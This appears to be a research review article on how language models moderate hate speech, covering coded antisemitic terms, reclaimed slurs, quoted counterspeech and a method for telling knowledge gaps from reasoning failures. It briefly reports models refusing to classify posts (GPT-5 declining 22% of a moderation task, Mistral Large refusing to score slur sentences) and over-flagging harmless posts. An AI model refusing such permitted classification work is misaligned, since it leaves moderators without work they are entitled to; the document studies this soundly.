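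Kaushik and Hasan mainly blame a system that judges each message separately. That would explain the "monkey" exchange better than a vocabulary gap would, since the racist use of the word is well known. Their study shows that coded abuse reached players, but it did not establish why. They had no access to Roblox's scores and sent no messages of their own, so they couldn't check whether Roblox would have hidden the same insult in plainer words.

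The study also can't show how common such abuse is. In a test on 2,000 conversations that the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-OSS-120B found 71% of the unsafe ones, and only 31% of those it flagged were unsafe. The researchers add that they may not have recognised some of the younger players' slang. Abuse in a code that neither they nor the model knew would be missing from the results, so the study probably undercounts the posts that vocabulary gaps would let through.

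Roblox has since strengthened its filters and begun to rephrase some messages automatically instead of hiding words. Dataconomy reports that the new system misses one-twentieth as many attempts to share or request personal information as the old one did. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Roblox could detect up to 98% of attempts to share such information in English. These figures don't cover hate speech, and as that article's title suggests, progress in English hasn't carried over to every language. Roblox has turned off chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

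### Reports of antisemitic incidents

A model may do better when someone has already explained a coded term. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (July 2026), Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested two older models on short reports of antisemitic incidents ranging from graffiti to assault. They used 4,410 reports from the AMCHA Initiative, which monitors American universities, and 4,522 from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL). They also had a language model write reports of harmless events, such as a Jewish folk dance class, to check for false alarms.

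| Share of reports labelled antisemitic | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with definitions | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMCHA incidents | 93.6% | 93.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| ADL incidents | 97.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Harmless events | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 13.4% |

The definitions explained antisemitism and each type of incident, but not slurs or codes. Adding them raised the share of ADL reports that GPT-4o missed from 2.4% to 9.2%, perhaps because they gave it a narrower idea of what counted. If so, the extra misses came from the wording of the policy rather than from gaps in the model's vocabulary.

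The models also had to say what type of antisemitism each report described. One report concerned a chalked message, "Ye was Right", which endorsed antisemitic remarks by the rapper Kanye West. Without definitions, GPT-4o labelled it as denigration but missed that it also invoked historical antisemitic ideas. With definitions, it gave both labels. The report had already stated that the message referred to a rapper's antisemitic comments, so the definitions helped GPT-4o categorize the reference rather than recognize it.

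Halevy and colleagues conclude that the models have a limited understanding of antisemitic history and symbols, but their results support this only indirectly. Definitions helped most with the two types that depend heavily on this knowledge, raising GPT-4o's F1 from 62% to 75% for historical antisemitism and from 57% to 74% for genocidal expression. Without definitions, however, GPT-4o scored lower on bullying (38%) and discrimination (43%), which require much less historical knowledge. The researchers had expected the historical types to be harder. They suggest that the models were trained on a lot of text about well-known antisemitic ideas, while bullying depends on personal relationships that a short report may not describe.

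GPT-4o did much worse on ordinary student newspapers. The researchers labelled 224 articles that mentioned Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza, and found that 19 reported an antisemitic incident. Given definitions, GPT-4o identified 10 of the 19 and wrongly flagged 27 other articles. Nineteen articles are too few to give a reliable miss rate. Newspapers usually explain unfamiliar terms to their readers, so obscure vocabulary probably doesn't explain most of the nine misses.

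## Harmless posts that are flagged because of a word

A gender-queer Twitter user, meaning one whose gender falls outside the usual norms, posted that they wished for another queer coworker. If the post had used a harsher slur for the same group, a moderation model would have correctly identified the word as demeaning to LGBTQ people and flagged the post under a policy that prohibits slurs, even though the user was only hoping for a colleague like themselves.

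The model would define the slur correctly, but it might not have learned that the group has reclaimed the word. Or it might have learned this in training and failed to apply it, although "another" implies that the author also belongs to the group. Asking the model to define the slur would reveal neither problem. The error with "cosmopolitan" is the reverse, because there the model hasn't learned the hateful sense.

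Reclaimed slurs are only one source of such errors. *HateCheck* (2020) has separate tests for reclaimed slurs, for harmless words that look the same as slurs, and for abuse of groups that hate speech policies don't protect. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services and found that all of them wrongly flagged some harmless uses of slurs.

### Posts by gender-queer authors

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues tested several models that are now old. From tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, they kept those that seemed to use a slur without contempt but that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, had rated highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight LGBTQ slurs ranging from "queer" to much harsher words.

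Six gender-queer annotators judged the posts, two to each post. They decided whether each post would be harmful if written by an insider, meaning someone the slur targets, and if written by an outsider. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful from an insider and 82.4% harmful from an outsider.

The researchers then asked three language models to rate the same posts. These are the F1 scores for finding the harmful ones when the author was an insider:

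| Model | Not told who the author was | Told the author was an insider | Told, with four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Giving the models information about the author helped only GPT-3.5. The worked examples, which explained the reasoning behind each judgement, helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 much more.

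In 464 of the posts, the text showed that the author was an insider, for instance by saying "some of us". The models should have found these easier, but none had an F1 score above 0.24 on them with any prompt. That figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because few of the posts seem to have been harmful. The recall scores differ in steps of about a fifteenth, which suggests that there were only about 15 harmful posts, and a low F1 is hard to avoid with so few. A model that caught 14 of the 15 and wrongly flagged a tenth of the rest would still score only about 0.38.

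GPT-3.5 did far worse. With no information about the author, it had a recall of 93% and a precision of 5%, so it must have flagged roughly 280 posts to catch 14 harmful ones, including about 60% of the harmless posts. Mistral, with the worked examples, flagged only about 5% of the harmless posts but missed two thirds of the harmful ones.

The models' scores also depended more on the choice of slur than people's judgements did. Which slur filled the blank explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores when the prompt didn't mention the author. The share for the models fell as the researchers added context.

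These error rates don't apply to everything gender-queer people post, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that one classifier had already rated as toxic. Those tweets are probably hard for other models to classify too.

### Community members disagree too

The annotators in that study mostly agreed, partly because the researchers dropped 88 cases in which one annotator saw clear harm and the other saw none. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues found much less agreement in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which is unrelated to de Kock and colleagues' work on cryptolects. They collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (an insult for women). Twenty-one people from the communities that have reclaimed these words annotated the posts, six each for the n-word and f-word and nine for the b-word.

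The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.80 counts as high:

| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclaimed use is this, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Should a model report it if an insider wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Should a model report it if an outsider wrote it? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

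Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post joking about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one connected it with Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. In interviews, annotators also described different histories with the words. One trans interviewee regarded the f-word as belonging to gay men and didn't feel entitled to reclaim it.

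The group was small, and the researchers recruited it through networks for people who work in AI. But annotators in a much larger project also had trouble agreeing about English posts. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, had 165 native speakers, some LGBTQ and some not, judge whether 4,983 posts used LGBTQ terms in a reclaimed way. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English.

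Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the share of annotators who would report each post. The scores were closer to that share when annotators assumed an outsider had written the post (an average difference of 0.22) than when they assumed an insider had (0.30). The gap between the two assumptions was widest for the n-word, where the average differences were 0.14 and 0.42, and Perspective never scored a post containing that word below 0.40. For the b-word, its scores were slightly closer under the insider assumption, perhaps because so many people now use the word casually.

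One of the largest gaps was for a post that had nothing to do with reclamation. It said smoking 20 cigarettes at once was insane, using the British slang word for cigarettes that is also a short form of the anti-gay f-word. Perspective's score was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the post.

### Do definitions help?

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight newer systems on the same 300 posts. Four were built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat). The study compared each system's answer, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the annotators' majority view.

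The systems agreed poorly with the annotators. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 for the three words together, and nearly every system scored below zero for the n-word. The annotators considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only when the prompt included definitions.

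The n-word result is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because the human annotators agreed with each other no more than they would have at random. Their alpha for the n-word was −0.025 when Chance and colleagues merged the two kinds of reclaimed use they had asked about. A majority vote with so little agreement is mostly noise, and no model could match it reliably.

WildGuard failed much more clearly, flagging every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, but a platform that used it to moderate posts would get the same result.

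Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. F1 for identifying reclaimed posts rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service. It fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat, where usually more than half of the label changes were for the worse.

The definitions may not explain all of the gains. The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had done when they judged whether a use was reclaimed. The shorter prompt did not, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the models the same assumption as the annotators.

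ShieldGemma received a simpler change, an extra line in its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The line lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general loss of sensitivity that will let more real abuse through. That is a little harsh, since the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts. For the n-word, though, the two drops were almost the same (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the drop was larger for derogatory posts.

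Even when the prompt gave no definitions, the models wrote about empowerment, playfulness and LGBTQ identity, which suggests that they had already learned something about reclamation. They wrote less about the n-word and seldom mentioned Black people when explaining why a use was reclaimed. When the prompt included definitions, the models repeated its vocabulary whichever label they chose. For example, "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in their explanations of why a post was derogatory.

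These models are all older than the current ones, which may do better. But the annotators' disagreement limits how well any model can do from the text alone.

### Slurs in friendly sentences

Other systems differ widely in how they respond to the same slur. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on about 1.3 million generated sentences. Each combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, and a stock phrase, and most also had an extra clause or a call to action. About 960,000 were hateful, 320,000 positive and 60,000 neutral. Some group names were slurs, which produced sentences such as "All [slur] are great people."

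Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated these sentences as hateful despite the praise. The other five systems (OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective) gave more weight to the sentence as a whole. Claude gave praise containing slurs for Black people scores of 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave it 0.02 to 0.14. OpenAI's service seems to flag sentences that score about 0.40 or higher, so it would not have flagged these.

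The systems don't divide cleanly into these two camps. Praise containing the most severe slur for Black people scored 0.62 on average across the systems. Even if Claude and Mistral's service had both given it the maximum of 1, the rest would have averaged more than 0.4, so both the slur and the positive wording affected their scores. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, which makes its results less reliable than the others'.

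It is also unclear which camp is right. Fasching and Lelkes classify these sentences as implicit hate speech, and an outsider who praises a group by its slur is still using the slur. The sentences don't indicate who is speaking, so they show how a system treats a slur with little other context, but not whether it would recognise a reclaimed use from clues like those in Dorn and colleagues' tweets.

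The choice of system matters more than the wording of the instructions, at least for ordinary prompts. The researchers tried 10 prompts, some with definitions of hate speech, on the four general-purpose models, and each model gave very similar answers to all 10. Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use to moderate posts, though Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that they are using or seriously considering these or similar ones, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

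### Quoting hate to oppose it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who posts that Jews are born greedy uses a hateful claim. Someone who replies that this claim comes from medieval stereotypes only mentions it, but the reply contains most of the same words.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested whether older models could distinguish the use of hateful language from its mention in counterspeech (*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, 2024). GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of the counterspeech as hate speech, and Perspective flagged 20% as toxic. GPT-4's error rate ranged from 12% for replies defending Jews to zero for replies defending disabled people.

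GPT-4 flagged 29% of the replies with quotation marks and 7% of the others. These percentages are consistent with 2 replies out of 7 and 6 out of 83, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but a larger test on replies to misinformation also found a difference (25% against 10%). The hateful or false wording inside quotation marks may be stronger, since people tend to quote a claim when they want to distance themselves from it.

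The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it answered this question incorrectly and 4.5% of those where it answered correctly. Confusing mention with use is therefore a likely cause of the false alarms, although some replies may just be hard to interpret, which could lead to both errors.

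GPT-4 did much better with a prompt that explained the distinction, gave examples, and told it to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech it labelled as hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%.

Experts wrote the counterspeech in the hate speech test, and much of it politely corrects a claim. Replies on social media can be much ruder. In one post from the study by Chance and colleagues, the writer strings together several slurs in a mock-stupid voice to ridicule people who pose as Nazis, then tells them off for talking that way. Perspective's score for the post was 0.62 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it if an insider had posted it.

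The gender-queer annotators in Dorn and colleagues' study were also less likely to see harm in an outsider's post when it mentioned a slur (by quoting it, discussing it, or describing someone saying it) than when it used one.

### Insults such as "bigot" and "incel"

People who object to hate often insult the person they are replying to. "Only a bigot would say that" and "ok incel" both contain a hostile word, but neither attacks a protected group. If the original post used a coded term such as "cosmopolitan", a system that mainly reacts to hostile words could allow it and flag the reply.

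This is plausible, but none of these studies measured how often a model flags "bigot" or "incel". Neither word is among the 125 groups in Fasching and Lelkes' test. The closest are groups such as racists, Nazis, fascists and members of the alt-right, but Fasching and Lelkes mainly discuss sentences praising these groups. Mistral's moderation service gave praise of Ku Klux Klan members an average score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. Praise of alt-right members scored 0.96 with Mistral's service and 0.00 with GPT-4o.

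Mistral's service seems to react to the name of a hateful group regardless of what the sentence says about it, so it might also flag someone who condemns the group. The hateful sentences don't show whether it would. Those about ideological groups averaged 0.56 across the seven systems, compared with 0.82 for those about sexual orientation, so the systems treated political targets as at least partly protected. But nearly all of these sentences also included some form of incitement, such as a demand to exterminate the group, which a platform might remove whoever the target was. A high score is therefore little evidence of how the same system would treat "you're a bigot".

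Whether a flag is a mistake also depends on its category. OpenAI's moderation service gives separate scores for hate, which must be based on a characteristic such as race or religion, and for harassment, which can have any target. It could reasonably give "what an incel" a fairly high harassment score and a low hate score. If a platform combined the two scores and called the result hate speech, it would wrongly accuse the post's author even though both scores were reasonable.

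Researchers could test this easily by taking real replies to hateful posts, replacing "bigot" with a milder word such as "person", and comparing the scores. They would also need to include messages that use "bigot" to harass someone, because a system that always ignored the word would do well on a test that contained only counterspeech.

### The case for flagging every slur

A platform may have good reasons to flag every slur. It usually doesn't know who wrote a post, and the author's identity made a great difference to Dorn and colleagues' annotators. On their figures, if insiders write a share $p$ of the posts, the share that is harmful is

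$$0.155p+0.824(1-p)$$

which is more than half whenever $p$ is below about 48%. Unless insiders write nearly half of the posts containing a slur, a platform that knows nothing else about them would be right more often than not if it treated them all as harmful. The true break-even point is probably higher, because these templates came from insiders' tweets, and outsiders who use slurs often write things that are much worse.

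Reclaimed uses may also be rare. Ferrando and colleagues searched for words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find more of them, but their annotators considered only 147 of the 1,711 English posts (9%) reclaimed. A model that never recognised reclamation would therefore have labelled 91% of the posts correctly. This imbalance also makes reclaimed uses harder to learn. Casazza (2026), in *UniBO-FICLIT at MultiPRIDE*, trained a model on Italian tweets from the same project, and it was more reliable on tweets without reclaimed slurs than on tweets with them. But a post that doesn't reclaim a slur isn't necessarily hateful, since it may quote or discuss the word.

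A strict rule is also harder to evade. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can disguise their own views as a mention of someone else's, and anyone can claim to belong to a group.

Flagging every slur mostly harms the people whom the rule is supposed to protect. It also wastes much of a language model's ability, since a word list can do the same with far less computation. Not knowing who wrote a post doesn't justify flagging it when the post itself makes that clear, as in the 464 posts on which Dorn and colleagues' models did worst. Meta and Twitch both say they allow reclaimed slurs when the intention is clear, so a system that flags such posts breaks their rules.

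A platform could try to work out who the author is. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes a system that uses people's tweets and profiles to estimate how likely they are to belong to the LGBTQ community, and combines this estimate with the text of the post. A list of users who are probably gay could do far more harm than wrongly deleting a joke. In a note published with their code, Tedeschini and Fasulo say they don't endorse using it to identify or expose anyone. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities at all, because it supports surveillance.

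Correctly guessing that a post's author is an insider would not always settle whether the post is harmful. When Dorn and colleagues' annotators assumed an insider had written the posts, they still saw harm in some, mostly those where the author was calling someone else the slur.

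## Telling a knowledge gap from a reasoning failure

A model that labels "Cosmopolitans are greedy liars" acceptable may never have learned that antisemites use "cosmopolitan" for Jews, or it may have learned this and failed to apply it. A glossary should fix the first problem but might do little for the second, so the distinction matters. The label alone doesn't show which problem a model has, but asking the model a few more questions usually does.

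### Three questions

First, the evaluator asks the model only what "cosmopolitan" can mean on a white-supremacist forum. Next, in a new conversation, the evaluator gives the model the policy and the post and asks for a verdict. Finally, in another new conversation, the evaluator repeats the request for a verdict with an added line explaining that antisemites use the word for Jews. The conversations must be separate, or the model's own definition will become part of the prompt for the verdict.

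For a post that breaks the rules, the answers point to these explanations:

| Defines the term | Verdict | Verdict with the meaning supplied | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Wrong | Right | A knowledge gap caused the error |
| No | Wrong | Wrong | A knowledge gap, plus a reasoning failure |
| Yes | Wrong | Right | The model had the meaning but chose the wrong sense |
| Yes | Wrong | Wrong | The model chose the wrong sense despite the reminder, or misapplied the rule |
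| No | Right | Right | The rest of the post gave it away, or the model guessed |

If a model can define the term but still gets the verdict wrong after the reminder, the evaluator can tell it that the writer of the post meant Jews. A model that still allows the post is misapplying the rule.

The same questions work for false positives. With a reclaimed slur, the evaluator would ask the model whether the targeted group has reclaimed the word, then add that fact to the prompt.

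None of the studies below tested a single model on all three questions about the same posts, so their evidence is less clear-cut than the table.

### Where the test misleads

The wording of a question can hint at the answer. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 whether sentences contained a dogwhistle, and it found none in 20% of them. When they added "If it does, please identify the dog whistle", that figure fell to 8%, although the extra words contained no information about the sentences. The word "secretly" had a similar effect on GPT-3.

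Giving the model a term's meaning is an even stronger hint. A model that has just read that "cosmopolitan" is antisemitic code might flag every post containing the word. An evaluator who tested only hateful posts would then mistakenly conclude that the definition had fixed the problem. The test therefore also needs harmless posts that use the word, such as one about a cosmopolitan city.

A model's refusal to classify a post can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, asked GPT-5 to classify 1,178 posts that combined text with an image, and it refused 261 (22%). When they presented the task as a trial, with a prosecutor and a defender arguing over each post, it refused only 77, although the model's underlying knowledge was the same.

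Lucky guesses are a problem because a verdict has only two possible values. A model that tossed a coin each time would be wrong without the definition and right with it on about a quarter of the posts, as if the definition had filled a gap. It would also go from right to wrong on about another quarter. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting the number of right-to-wrong changes from the number of wrong-to-right changes.

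The model may also be right and the label wrong or disputable. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four models on the HateCheck test sentences and found 26 where all four disagreed with the label. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels them non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group. But the prompt asked only whether each text was hate speech, without giving HateCheck's definition, so it would be unfair to call these reasoning failures. The label for "what an incel" could be disputed for the same reason.

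Sometimes the information needed to judge a post is only in the surrounding thread. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, had people label about 10,000 sentences from Stormfront and let them open earlier messages. The annotators did so for 22.7% of the hateful sentences and 8.0% of the others, usually because they didn't know some slang or couldn't tell whom the writer was attacking. One sentence remarked that "they" now just needed to feed, educate and police themselves. Only the thread made clear that "they" were people of African origin, and an early classifier labeled the sentence not hateful. Neither a definition nor more careful reasoning would have helped. An evaluator should therefore also test the model on the post with the surrounding messages before attributing the error to the model.

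### How much recall depends on knowledge

A simple formula shows how the two kinds of error add up. Let $K$ mean that the model knows the coded term in a violating post. Then

$$\text{recall}=P(K)\times P(\text{flag}\mid K)+P(\text{not }K)\times P(\text{flag}\mid\text{not }K)$$

We estimate $P(K)$ by the share of incel terms that Llama 3.3 defined correctly, which was 44.7% with the shortest prompt and 90.3% with ten example posts. Nobody has measured the flag rates, so we assume that the model flags 80% of violating posts when it knows the term and 30% when it doesn't. The second rate is above zero because some of those posts are openly hostile anyway.

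| Share of violating posts | 44.7% of terms known | 90.3% of terms known |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, term known | 35.8% | 72.2% |
| Flagged, term unknown | 16.6% | 2.9% |
| Missed, term unknown | 38.7% | 6.8% |
| Missed, term known | 8.9% | 18.1% |

Recall, the sum of the first two rows, rises from about 52% to 75%. Misses with an unknown term fall from about 39 points to 7, but misses with a known term double from 9 to 18. They double because the model's vocabulary covers the term in twice as many posts, not because its reasoning has become worse. Four fifths of the misses involve an unknown term before the improvement, but only about a quarter do afterwards, so a team that fixes its model's vocabulary should expect most of the remaining misses to involve known terms.

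Ignorance doesn't cause all of the first 39 points either. If the model learned every term, recall would rise 28 points to 80%, but it would still miss the posts that make up the other 11 points. The test therefore includes a second verdict with the meaning supplied, because a model that doesn't know a term can miss the post for some other reason.

The gain depends heavily on the assumed flag rates. It equals the increase in $P(K)$ multiplied by the difference between the two rates, or 0.456 × 0.5 ≈ 0.23. On a forum where coded terms usually appear alongside open abuse, the model might flag 70% of posts even without knowing the term. The same improvement in vocabulary would then add less than 5 percentage points.

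The definition rates only roughly approximate $P(K)$. They weight every word equally, although some words appear in posts far more often than others. The higher rate is also partly due to help from the example posts. The formula also ignores precision.

### Noticing, identifying and defining a dogwhistle

Kruk and colleagues made an early attempt to separate these steps. They collected 100 sentences from Reddit and the US Congress. Half contained a dogwhistle from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues, a quarter used such a word innocently, and a quarter contained no such word. Four models had to decide whether each sentence contained a dogwhistle and, if so, identify and define it. For comparison, 62 crowd workers did the same task but chose the term and its definition from lists of seven options.

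| Accuracy | Noticing | Identifying | Defining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 66.8% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 59.8% | 54.6% |
| Mixtral | 68.0% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 81.0% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, with worked examples | 86.6% | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemini, with worked examples | 86.7% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

These figures overstate how well the models did, because a model that correctly found nothing in an innocent sentence apparently got credit in all three columns. GPT-4's accuracy and F1 scores together imply that, without worked examples, it noticed about 45 of the 50 dogwhistles, identified about 19 and correctly defined about 13. Most of its failures were dogwhistles it noticed but didn't identify. The models often flagged the right sentence but picked out other provocative words that weren't code.

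This drop could come from either kind of error, since a model that has never learned a coded meaning has no reason to pick out that word. But GPT-4 did much better when Kruk and colleagues told it which term was a dogwhistle and asked only for the meaning. It gave a fully correct definition for 69% of the terms and at least a partial one for 85%. Adding three to seven example sentences didn't increase the share of fully correct answers. GPT-4 had therefore probably learned many meanings that it failed to notice in use. The comparison is loose, because the two tests may not have used the same terms and the second told GPT-4 which term to define. But the worked examples raised the number of dogwhistles it identified from about 19 to 31, which would be surprising if it had never learned them.

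In a second task, the researchers gave the models a dogwhistle, its definition and about ten sentences containing it, and asked which sentences used the coded sense. The test had 124 sentences covering 13 terms. Because the answers varied, the researchers repeated each question up to five times and kept only the answers that never changed. GPT-4's precision for coded uses reached 96.2%, though its recall fell somewhat. Gemini and Mixtral did worse, partly because they often refused or gave inconsistent answers.

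The prompt contained the definition, so the remaining errors were in identifying which sense each sentence used. A precision of 96.2% suggests that GPT-4 could do this well when given the definition, but the figure covers only sentences on which it was consistent, and a moderation system must also handle the rest.

The method did less well on ordinary text. Kruk and colleagues ran it on more than 100,000 passages, and GPT-4 labelled 16,550 as coded. They checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85.3% were correct. Some of the errors came from the glossary, which defined "terrorist" as code for Muslims but didn't mention that Reddit users also applied it to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raised precision to 89.4%.

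In most of the remaining errors, GPT-4 identified the right sense of the term, but the speaker wasn't using it to attack anyone. In 2001, for example, Congresswoman Cynthia McKinney was criticising the association between Muslims and terrorism when she warned that Muslims feared the American campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. These errors come from the same confusion of use and mention that makes models flag counterspeech, and a better definition of "terrorist" wouldn't fix them.

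All four models are now well out of date, so these scores say little about current ones.

### Errors with familiar words

A model can also misjudge a sentence in which every word is familiar, such as "I really can't stand women like you." Wang and Song examined this in September 2026 with four current models from Chinese developers. They made seven versions of each of 421 HateCheck templates, changing only the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants.

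For each group $g$, they calculated the excess error

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\right)$$

where $T$ is the set of templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misjudges template $t$ for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. A positive value means that the model makes more mistakes about that group than about the other six in identical sentences. These are the results for the hateful templates:

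| Model | Templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses for women | Excess misses for women, with a definition of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 points | – |

Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was above 95% for all four models, so an overall score would have hidden the difference.

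Ignorance of the word "women" can't explain it. The models might not have known that the policy protected women, so Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps for Hy4 and DeepSeek narrowed a little, but neither change was statistically significant. The models still gave the wrong verdict with this information, which points to a reasoning failure.

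The models' explanations suggest that they interpreted the same sentence differently depending on the group it mentioned. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but it described the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Either reading is defensible, since "like you" addresses one person, but applying one to women and the other to trans people is not. Hy4 showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the sentence about women but caught it for other groups, and DeepSeek did so in 9 of 16. Wang and Song classified the explanations using automatic text patterns, and an explanation doesn't prove what caused a verdict. But a moderator who relied on these explanations would still get inconsistent advice.

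The definition's one clear effect was unhelpful. It covers national and ethnic origin but doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 sentences that it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list. Wang and Song contrast this strict reading of the list with the models' failure to apply its entry for sex. But Hy4 was arguably following the rule it was given, and the fault lay in a definition that didn't match the labels.

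For her bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) varied the definition of hate speech instead of the group. She ran two small, older models on all 3,728 HateCheck sentences with each of seven definitions, including versions of Meta's and Reddit's policies and an article of the Croatian criminal code. Llama 3 8B misclassified 355 of the sentences under all seven definitions, and Qwen 2.5 7B misclassified 228.

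More than half of these persistent errors were counterspeech that quoted or referred to hate, such as "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful." Others included negated stereotypes, insults aimed at individuals, and reclaimed slurs. The wording of the definition mattered, but Llama correctly passed only 34% of the quoted counterspeech with the best one, which was based on Reddit's policy, and 3% with the most basic.

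Dragomir used the same HateCheck labels for every definition of hate speech, so some of the 355 may be disagreements about the definition. This is more likely for insults aimed at individuals than for sentences that plainly condemn hate.

Newer models are much better at this. MiniMax, one of the four models in Wang and Song's study, correctly passed 84% of the same 173 quotations. Its explanations for the 27 it flagged often noted that the writer was quoting someone but still counted the derogatory words against the writer, so it misapplied the rule despite having the meaning and the context.

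### Slang gaps and misaligned reasoning

Sun and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure in an analysis of errors on posts that combine text and images. In their system, one instance of a model acts as prosecutor, another as defender and a third as judge. If the prosecutor finds nothing suspicious, the system dismisses the case without a debate.

Their example of a knowledge gap is a meme captioned with a complaint that someone put too much soap in the dishwasher. "Dishwasher" is a demeaning slang term for a woman, but the prosecutor interpreted the word as a kitchen appliance, and the system approved the meme without a debate.

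In their example of misaligned reasoning, the system gave the correct label for the wrong reason, so an evaluation that checked only labels would count it as a success. The post paired a picture about camels with a remark that it might appeal to certain Muslims. The system correctly called this religious hate but explained that the post portrayed Muslims as primitive, when the writer was insinuating bestiality.

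Sun and colleagues give one example of each failure and don't count how often either occurs. They inferred the causes from the system's output. Nobody prompted the model to explain what "dishwasher" can mean as an insult, so it may have been able to define the slang but failed to recognize it here. The test above would have shown which failure this was with two more prompts.

The debate itself provides better evidence about reasoning. When Qwen3-VL-Plus played all three roles, its accuracy rose from 32% to 52% on the hardest posts, in which harmless words and pictures combine into something hateful, or hateful ones into something harmless. Its accuracy on the easy posts fell slightly, from 94% to 93%. The debate used no other model or reference work, so the gain on the hardest posts must have come from better use of knowledge already in the model.

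In one case, GPT-4o did not flag a post about weeds among white roses when it judged the post alone. The debate system, with GPT-4o as judge, connected the flowers with the people in the picture and recognised the racist metaphor. A reader can work out that metaphor from ordinary words and the image, but the dishwasher insult is harder to work out for anyone who has never seen it before.

### Does longer reasoning help?

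Many current models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This has had mixed results on reasoning failures, though in principle it should help, since a model can list a term's possible senses and check each one against the post.

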